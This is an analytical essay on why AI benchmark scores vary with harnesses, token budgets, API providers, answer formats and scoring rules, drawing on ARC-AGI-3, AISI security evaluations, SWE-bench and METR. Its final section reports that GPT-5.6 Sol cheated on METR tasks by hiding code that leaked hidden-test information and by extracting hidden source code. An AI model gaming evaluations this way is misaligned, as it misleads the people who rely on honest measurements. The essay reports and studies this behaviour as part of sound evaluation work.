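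Neither result shows how well the harness would work on games its designers couldn't see. NVIDIA says the core of AVO stayed the same when it moved from chip programming to games, but the company based parts of the game interface on VISTA, another system that had played ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents says its customers use the same harness, but the game loop builds on PRO-LONG, a research harness that ARC Prize had worked with on early tests of the benchmark. The public games had also been available for months, so Opus 5's training data could include discussions of them, though there is no direct evidence that it does.

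A perfect score on the public games doesn't require a model. To show this, the foundation released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying moves people had made.

Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* describes a less extreme example of outside help. Agno, a company that sells agent software, reported that a small Gemini Flash model scored 37.33 on the public games. With notes that GPT-5.6 had written about the same games, the model scored 96.42. The notes contained what players are meant to discover for themselves, so they supplied most of the ability being tested. Using such notes may be a sensible way for a business that repeats the same tasks every day to save money, but the higher score is little evidence of how the small model would handle a new game.

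### A small open model that writes code

The ARC Prize competition avoids some of these problems, because entrants can't see the games that decide the ranking. "The Duck", an entry from the research group Tufa Labs, won the first milestone prize, which covered entries submitted by June 30, 2026. It uses Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run locally.

The Duck turns the game state into Python variables. The model writes a few lines of code, runs them, makes a move, looks at the result and repeats. It can examine the board as text, as an image or through a tool that picks out regions. Tufa Labs found that adding hand-designed tools made the model play worse, and attributed its gains mainly to better models and using images.

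Like the Standard harness, The Duck drops its oldest messages to make room for new ones. This may do less harm in The Duck if the model has saved what it needs in Python, where a map or a tested rule remains available after the messages that produced it are dropped.

The other two prizewinners used a different open model, Gemma-4-31B, and had it choose moves directly. The designer of the third-place entry had built components to generate and compare several candidate moves, but got the best result with all of them turned off. The designer also found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict competition rankings, which is another reason to be cautious about the perfect scores from NVIDIA and Strands Agents.

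### Which score belongs to the model

ARC Prize originally refused to use any special harness for official scores. It wanted to know how a model handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for, like a person sitting down to play at the testing center. If engineers build the right strategy into the harness, the score partly measures the engineers' work. A shared interface also lets people compare models from different companies without wondering whether one had better settings.

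*ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of harnesses that researchers had designed around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 and stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three target games, so the harness did help on at least one game it wasn't designed for. The example supports only the weaker conclusion that such help is unreliable.

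The main objection to the Standard harness is that it puts some models in a situation their training didn't prepare them for. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning as the conversation continues, but the harness removes it every turn. This is a little like giving GPT-3.5 a chess game in separate chat messages. In both cases, the model may have the skill, but the format makes it hard to use.

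The comparison with human testers also supports keeping the model's reasoning between moves. People in the testing center had no computer to run code on, so a harness with a Python sandbox gives a model a tool they lacked. But they could remember their thoughts from earlier moves, and in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness is.

Using the same minimal setup for every model may still have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

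In response to OpenAI, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted general settings that any customer can use but ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

Chollet's rule works well for most of these cases. It allows retained reasoning and compaction but excludes replayed human moves and notes from earlier games. AVO and the Strands harness are harder to classify because each combines a general agent with an interface adapted to ARC-AGI-3. Testing them on the semi-private games would be more informative than arguing about how general they are.

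Astra's near-perfect score needed both a better model and a harness that let it use its own earlier work. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%, though on different games, so The Next Web's headline goes too far in crediting the harness and not the model. Since the adapter gave Astra no information about the games, 99.9% is the better estimate of what its weights can do. The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing Astra with models that ARC Prize has tested only on the Standard harness. ARC Prize now plans to publish and label both scores.

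### Pokémon playthroughs

Developers also use complete playthroughs of commercial video games as evidence of ability. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed*, streamed on the channel GPT_Plays_Pokemon, with a harness that showed it only the screen. Strands Agents quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Fable 5 finished the same game with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model must do more itself with such a harness than with one that reads the map or the player's position from the game's memory. But a finished game doesn't show how many moves the model wasted or how often it would fail on another attempt, and a harness that shows only the screen may still help the model remember what it has done. *FireRed* is also an old game with many published guides, so a model may know much of the route before it starts. For these reasons, Sol could finish *FireRed* and still score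 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI had to rerun the benchmark to show that the harness had contributed to the low score.

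## Long tasks under different token budgets

OpenAI raised its model's ARC-AGI-3 score by changing what the model could remember. Evaluators have raised scores on other long tasks by letting models work longer, much as more reasoning helped o4-mini at chess. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), studied this effect on seven benchmarks in June 2026. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* presented the results to a wider audience and added new estimates of how fast models are improving.

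### How the runs worked

The main experiment used three Claude models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple harness on five benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets jobs to do through a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects
- FrontierMath
- Humanity's Last Exam, without its multiple-choice questions
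- the hard part of HealthBench

The researchers added AISI's existing results from two security tests. These results covered a partly different set of models. One test is a set of 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

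The caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. Everything the model reads counts toward the cap, and an agent rereads its history at every turn, so it reaches the cap quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns took about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. The harness compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half of the main experiment's runs, the harness returned only a confirmation that the answer had been saved. In the other half, it showed whether the answer was correct, and a correct answer ended the run. Another language model stopped a run as stalled if it judged that at least three submissions in a row meant the same thing. Each model made five runs per task with feedback and five without.

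### Gains by type of task

The table compares scores at the tested cap with scores at a budget typical of published evaluations. Where published budgets varied, it uses the largest. Each gain is an average over the models, measured in percentage points except on HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Tested cap | Gain | Progress at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
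| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models still improving |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Newer models mostly still improving |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Most models level |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | All six level |
| Capture the flag | not given | 50 million | not given | All ten models still improving |
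| The Last Ones | not given | 100 million | not given | Three of five models still improving |

"Still improving" means that the last doubling of the budget added at least 0.3 points. This is a low bar, since two late successes among a model's 430 runs with feedback on Terminal-Bench would meet it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both leveled off on The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability and Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps. AISI's earlier study of seven models, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found no plateau.

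The July post gives three other figures, none of which appears in the June paper. They don't all measure the same thing. The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* repeated all three.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) compared budgets of 10 million and 50 million tokens and found that models solved about 8% of security exercises only with more than 10 million. This is a share of the exercises, so it doesn't mean that any model's score rose by 8 points. A model that solves one of these exercises in one run out of five gets only a fifth of the credit for it.

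The second is a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. AISI doesn't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. The models' average scores at the caps were 66% and 67%, so a relative gain of 25% would be about 13 points. Either reading is compatible with the small software gains in the table, which start from budgets of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, because most of the benefit evidently comes at smaller budgets.

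The third is a gain of about 22% with up to 5 million tokens on "maths and academic tasks", for which the post cites only Humanity's Last Exam. This is almost certainly a relative gain, because the average gain in the paper was only 11.9 percentage points, even when measured from 64,000 tokens. It would mean a rise of 7 or 8 points to a final score of 42%. The 25% is therefore probably relative too.

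### Unfinished runs

Suppose a run would need T tokens to succeed, and the evaluator stops it at C. If T is no greater than C, the evaluator sees the success and knows T. Otherwise, the evaluator learns only that T is greater than C. Statisticians call this a censored observation, and a medical study has the same problem when it ends while some patients are still alive. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses the standard formula for the recorded value:

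$$\tilde{T}=\min\{T,\,C\}$$

In a hypothetical example, three runs each have a cap of 10 million tokens. One succeeds at 2 million, one succeeds at 7 million, and one is still going at the cap. Two thirds is the correct score for a budget of 10 million, but it does not estimate what the model could do with 30 million, because the third run might have succeeded at 11 million or might never have succeeded.

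Evaluators can also use runs with a high token cap to compute the score at every lower budget, by counting the successes reached within that budget. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way. The method assumes that a model wouldn't have worked differently under a tighter cap.

When a model runs out of tokens before finishing a task, the run doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded with more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, capped at 2.5 million tokens, always solved five of the six longest security exercises in AISI's set. It solved the sixth on every attempt once the evaluators removed the cap. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that in an international testing exercise, a model identified only as Model E tended to fail just as its tokens ran out, but a much larger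 budget barely helped it.

Luck also affects which runs finish. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of runs used up their budget, and on every task, many of the tested setups finished some runs but not others.

Why a run stops also matters. A cap fixed in advance stops every run at the same point, however well it is going. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats runs that reach such a cap as censored, but excludes runs that end because the agent wrote a command the software couldn't read, since that stop reflects the agent's own behavior.

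By this standard, most runs in the AISI study that ended without a confirmed answer are not simple cases of censoring. Without feedback, the cap ended 34% of runs on Terminal-Bench but less than 8% on each of the other four main benchmarks, and the check for repeated answers ended the rest. A flat curve on HealthBench therefore means that the models kept giving the same answer. A different prompt might have led them to try something else.

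### How the budget can change a ranking

Here is an invented example with three models and ten tasks. Each number is how many tasks the model has solved after using that many tokens.

| Model | 1 million | 10 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 9 |

A beats B at 1 million tokens, but B is ahead at 10 million. This is because A is quick on easy tasks but gets stuck on hard ones, while B works slowly and keeps making progress. C leads A at every budget, and its lead grows from one task to three and then four as the budget increases. Testing only at 1 million tokens would give the wrong ranking of A and B for anyone with a larger budget, and would make C look only slightly better than A.

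The AISI results look more like A and C. Newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets than older ones. They also scored higher at the cap on every benchmark with enough tasks to compare, though only barely on HealthBench. They solved tasks that the older models couldn't, and on all but HealthBench they succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. They used fewer tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks. But AISI says newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

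AISI also concludes that newer models gain more from extra tokens, but the paper's results support this clearly on only some of the benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's score rose with more tokens once it had begun to solve tasks, and compared the six models in all 15 possible pairs. The newer model had the steeper rise in 12 pairs on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. This pattern was even stronger on the capture-the-flag exercises. But the newer model was ahead in only nine pairs on SWE-Bench Pro, eight on Humanity's Last Exam and seven on HealthBench, which is about what chance would give.

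### Estimates of progress at a fixed budget

AISI tracks progress in security with a *time horizon*, the length of exercise at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Length here means AISI's estimate of how long the exercise would take a human expert. With 2.5 million tokens per exercise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

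A fixed token budget can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose the true horizon grows from one hour to eight over a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the budget limits the newest model to four hours, evaluators see only two doublings, or one every six months. The budget has little effect on the older model, which couldn't do the long tasks anyway.

AISI found this pattern when it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours, and the estimate for the best current models rose from about two hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Both are shorter than the earlier estimate of 4.7 months, partly because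 that estimate did not include Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which performed well above the old trend.

The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. In May, AISI's longest exercise took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer ones. AISI also said in May that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate horizons. The July estimates use a statistical method that can still produce a horizon in such cases, but the result depends more on the method's assumptions.

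The effect arises because longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts them off first. AISI checked this on 78 of its own exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, using the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task. It reports a power law between task length and tokens, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. It also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These figures don't match the exponent if it applies to the time a human needs. Even with an exponent of 1.0, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times. The exponent may instead apply to the number of tokens. AISI had not yet published the full analysis when the post appeared.

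AISI still uses the small budget so that new results can be compared with old ones. In July 2026, it found that, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 security exercises as the best models released four months before it. This four-month gap might be different with 50 million tokens. Estimates from other groups also depend on the token budget. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research found that security horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus's three-hour estimate for two of the best models was based on a budget of two million tokens.

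### More work or more guesses

A larger budget lets a model both work longer on one answer and submit more answers. The paper's figures roughly separate the two effects. On FrontierMath, submissions after the first added 6.4 points in total, while the larger budget added 11.7, so at least 5 points must have come from runs that needed more than a million tokens to reach a correct first answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 17.3 points, more than the larger budget did, so extra tries could explain the entire gain from the larger budget.

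Part of that gain depended on feedback. The larger budget added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam with feedback and 8.3 without. Users who ask such questions seldom have an answer key, so the lower figure is closer to what they could expect. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro but fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

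Feedback is less artificial in security exercises, where an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, and in coding tasks where the programmer can run the code. AISI thinks this is why extra tokens help most on such tasks.

Lenient marking probably does not explain the gains on Humanity's Last Exam. Another language model marked the answers, and if it sometimes accepted wrong ones, a model with many tries would eventually benefit. The researchers had two stronger models re-mark a sample and found that the original marker had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

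Evaluators can also divide the token budget among separate runs and report pass@k. At the caps, ten short runs solved 60.6% of Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 41.7% for one long run. On FrontierMath, ten short runs solved 65.3% and one long run solved 62.5%, but three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. Splitting the budget helped older models more on every benchmark, so it can also shrink the measured gap between older and newer models.

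Splitting a token budget into a few sessions can work better than using it all in one long session or dividing it among many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), after the harness had summarized their history a few times, coding agents improved no faster than they would have by starting again and keeping the best result. On a shape-packing puzzle with a total budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points.

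### Cost

In AISI's security tests, each doubling of the token budget raised scores by about the same number of points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens adds about as many points as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but uses ten times as many extra tokens. A run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model. Longer tasks can take far more tokens. AISI cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch and a recent model used up to a billion tokens.

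Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests with AISI, suggests choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten runs cost $20 in total and one succeeds, so a success costs $20. With a larger budget, the ten runs cost $50 and five succeed, at $10 each. With a still larger one, they cost $140 and seven succeed, at $20 each. AISI recommends looking for the lowest cost per success, here at the middle budget, to measure ability without overspending. That budget suits an estimate of what a cost-conscious attacker would do. But it produces two fewer successes than the largest budget, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do would have to pay for the largest.

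## Coding and question tests: settings, harnesses and scoring rules

Two testers can get different scores for the same model with the same token budget, even on multiple-choice questions. Some differences come from errors that hide the model's skill, such as a server returning only half an answer. Others come from choices that change what the test measures, such as which tools a coding agent may use. Evaluators should correct the errors and report the choices, but readers can't tell from two published scores alone which kind caused the difference.

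### Chance on a short test

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* examines possible causes of score differences at each step from the prompt to the grading. One of its examples is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. Popular software packages for running the test use the same questions but different prompts and sampling settings. EleutherAI's package sets the temperature to 0 and prompts the model to think step by step. OpenAI has two packages, with default temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, which word the request for a final letter differently.

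Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* presents this range as an effect of the configuration. But Epoch AI says that the differences were not statistically significant and that scores varied about as much when it kept the same implementation. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is roughly

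$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.77\times 0.23}{198}}\approx 0.03$$

or 3 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 6-point gap between the best and worst of several settings is unremarkable. The prompt may still matter a little, but 198 questions are too few to show it.

Smaller models may be more sensitive to how a test is implemented. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters through different implementations of the same tests. On three of four tests with free-form answers, the implementation explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the model did. The three models were close in size, though, so there may have been little difference between them.

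### Lost answers and API providers

Many companies host open models and sell access through an API. Copies of the same model should behave alike, but Epoch AI found large differences between providers on GPQA Diamond. According to The Decoder's description of Epoch AI's chart, which covers 15 providers, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on Together and on Fireworks' own API, and below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud.

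Much of this gap probably comes from missing or cut-off answers. Epoch AI found that Mancer rejected some requests for exceeding a rate limit, and that both Mancer and AtlasCloud returned some empty or cut-off answers. It retried each failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if the retries also failed. If a provider returns complete answers to only half the questions, and 80% of those answers are correct, the model scores 40% even though its ability hasn't changed. The route to a provider can also matter, as Epoch AI saw errors and cut-off answers from Fireworks when it reached Fireworks through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.

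Epoch AI counted errors as failures here to compare the providers. For its regular benchmark results, it normally makes sure no errors remain before reporting a score. The low figures can help someone choose a provider, but they are a poor measure of GLM-4.6 itself.

Some faults produce no error message. OpenRouter did not pass the reasoning-effort setting on to Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. Other providers cut answers off before they reached the advertised length limit. gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, so Epoch AI dropped providers that didn't allow that many.

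The same model's scores on AIME 2025 also varied by provider. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a chart by the testing company Artificial Analysis of each provider's median score over 32 runs. gpt-oss-120B scored 93.3% on eight providers, 83.3% on Google Vertex and 80.0% on Amazon. The test has 30 questions, so the top and bottom scores differ by four questions. Groq and Azure had only recently risen to 93.3%, which suggests they had fixed faults in how they ran the model.

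A model's score can also depend on which of a provider's interfaces is used. On tau-bench, a test in which a second language model plays a user, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the industry's standard one, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI doesn't explain the gap, but the standard interface may have discarded the model's earlier reasoning, as ARC Prize's Standard harness did with OpenAI's models.

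On coding tests, the computer that runs the model's programs can cause failures too. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six settings for memory and other resources. Under the strictest, the system shut a task down if it exceeded its reserved memory, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The benchmark's own leaderboard uses a more lenient system. Counting such a run as a failure is fair only if staying within the memory limit is part of the task; otherwise, the score understates the model's ability.

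### Harnesses for coding agents

SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real bugs in open-source software a model can fix, and checks each fix by running tests on the repaired code. Coding harnesses differ in the instructions they give the model and in their tools for searching and editing files. According to Epoch AI, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the tools especially important but doesn't say how much of the difference they account for.

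Several studies from late 2026 found much smaller average effects. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested whether agents can arrange scattered information into a sensible hierarchy. Across nine models, the average effect of each harness was between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. The largest difference for a single model was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) combined results from many benchmarks in a statistical model:

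$$\text{score}=\text{baseline}+\text{model effect}+\text{harness effect}+\text{benchmark effect}+\text{noise}$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst language models differed by 0.451, and the best and worst harnesses differed by 0.087, about a fifth as much. The formula assumes that a harness helps or hurts every model equally. If a harness raises one model's score by 10 points and lowers another's by 10, its average effect is zero, even though switching to it could reverse their ranking.

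Other results suggest that this assumption is often wrong. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no harness that was consistently best across seven models, but differences for individual models ranged from −14 to +9 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude did best with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, on two benchmarks but did better with OpenHands on Terminal-Bench. GPT never got its highest score with OpenAI's Codex harness. Kimi scored highest with a harness called openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, which the researchers link to errors that Kimi often makes and openJiuwen catches.

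Many small harness effects are probably chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of three harnesses. In the first run, the three scores were within 0.2 points. The scores in the second run alone would have suggested a harness effect, but no difference was statistically significant when both runs were combined. Epoch AI's gaps of 11 and 15 points are harder to dismiss as chance, though each is the largest gap among several harnesses and so tends to overstate the typical effect.

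Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and a leading product such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Tuning the harness separately for each model makes comparisons difficult, because testers may fit it to the benchmark.

### Scores from different tests in one table

Companies often compare models using scores from several testers. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) examined the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in one week of September 2026. Anthropic and Meta gave very different scores for the same two models on AutomationBench.

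| Published by | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26.9% | 19.6% |
| Meta | 50.3% | 46.7% |

Anthropic and Meta both report a higher score for Opus 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol. But comparing Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for Sol would put Sol ahead by almost 20 points. Marie suspects that the companies used different benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring rules.

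Two reports of the same score may come from a single measurement. Anthropic and Google both listed 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, but Google had copied the number from Anthropic's announcement. Meta listed 68.3% for the same model.

A single company's scores can also be hard to compare over time. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* found that in the table of SWE-bench Verified results published with Claude Opus 4.6, only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were comparable. Some changes in method are harmless. Anthropic has switched between averaging 5 and 10 runs on GPQA, which changes how noisy the score is but not its expected value. OpenAI made a more important change on AIME between o1 and o3, when it reduced the number of answers in a majority vote from 64 to 8. A vote among more answers more reliably picks the model's most common answer.

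Testing every model with the same procedure can change the ranking considerably. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. Nine of the ten moved at least three places in the ranking when the researchers standardized the procedure, and a single procedural choice could shift a score by more than 80 points. A shift that large probably depends more on whether the software could run the test or read the answers than on the model's skill at security.

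### An answer format that reversed a result

Answer format alone can move a model's score from zero to a good one. *Augur* (2026) describes a system for predicting how people will react to product and policy changes. Its fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B, which had to choose one of five actions, scored 73% with the prompt used in the finished system. With a generic prompt it scored 0%, because it gave actions that were not on the list. Fine-tuning had tied its output format closely to the first prompt. The test apparently had only 11 cases, but a fall to zero with the same weights still clearly indicates a format problem.

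A small effect of answer format can be mistaken for a loss of knowledge. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. On 300 common-sense questions, all 12 fine-tuned versions did worse than the original model, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the researchers repeated the questions and asked for only a letter, the fine-tuned models did 1.7 points better.

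The reversal is possible because a score depends on both whether the model picks the right answer and whether the grader can find it. In an invented example, the original model always follows the format and is right 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model is right 82% of the time but follows the format in only 94% of its answers, and the grader marks the other 6% wrong.

| Format | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
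|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then a set final line | 100% × 80% = 80% | 94% × 82% ≈ 77% | −3 |
| Letter only, which both models follow | 80% | 82% | +2 |

The real grader was more lenient because it searched the rest of the text when the final line was missing. That search could still pick the wrong option. An earlier version took the last option mentioned anywhere, so a model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong could lose the point. On one set of questions, this error created a false difference of 29.8 points.

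Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the models never lost their common sense, but asking for only a letter also removes the written reasoning. The fine-tuned models may retain the knowledge and still reach wrong answers when they reason at length, which would be a real loss for anyone who uses them that way. Results from a larger set of Greek questions support this more cautious reading. One fine-tuned Qwen model scored 6.6 points below the original model on common sense there. The gap was still 4.0 points when the researchers counted only answers with the required final line, so format seems to explain only part of it.

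The 3.0-point deficit and the 1.7-point lead are also small, equal to about nine and five questions out of 300. When the researchers retrained one model three times, changing only the random seed, its average score across mathematics, common sense and logic varied by 7.7 points. The same result in 12 out of 12 models is better evidence than a single comparison, but if all 12 models were compared with one run of the original model, a lucky score in that run would affect all 12 comparisons.

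No single answer format suits every question. On logic problems, asking for only a letter lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. These problems require written reasoning, so the letter-only format hid the skill they were meant to test.

Some grading errors occur whatever format the tester chooses. Greek uses a period to separate thousands, so 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred, but the grader read it as 17.5. This caused it to wrongly reject five of 1,100 answers, which changed the score by less than half a point, but every error penalized a model for writing numbers the Greek way.

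### Tests that reject correct programs

Coding benchmarks avoid most problems with reading answers because they run the model's program, but their tests can be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. This can happen if, for example, a test looks for a function name that isn't in the bug report. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them.

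That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, since OpenAI had picked problems where something seemed to be going wrong. A faulty test may still accept some correct solutions, so these 82 problems don't set an exact ceiling on the score. But they make small differences between the best models hard to interpret, because flaws in the benchmark may cause many of the remaining failures.

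OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce original human-written fixes, which the models had evidently seen in training. Remembering these fixes raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two effects don't simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. Scores may therefore reflect memory more than the ability to repair unfamiliar code.

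A test environment can also contain the answers. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger models on SWE-bench because the environment included each project's full history, with later changes, and the model read the existing solutions in it. Removing that history would correct an error in the test, since nobody fixing a new bug can look up its future solution.

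### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a model that finds such a shortcut. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This measure is like AISI's time horizon for security exercises, but uses a success rate of 50% instead of 80%.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
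| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better score without properly solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

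A simplified version of the calculation shows why the scoring rule matters so much. Suppose the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

where h is the 50% time horizon. If a model succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks, h is 12 hours. If counting its cheating as success raises that figure to 95%, h jumps to 152 hours, although the model has attempted nothing longer than eight hours. Once a model appears to succeed on nearly all the longest tasks, a few disputed attempts can move the estimate enormously.

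METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far longer than METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The lowest figure also depends on METR detecting the cheating and classifying it correctly.

The three rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves a task within the rules. This is useful to someone who needs honest work, but it may underestimate the model's skill, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means, but finding a hidden flaw takes a different skill from building the required program. Discarding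 attempts that involved cheating would be reasonable if the model cheated on a random selection of tasks, but it may have cheated more often on tasks it found difficult.

METR instead based its overall judgment on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, which led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have led to fewer disputed attempts.
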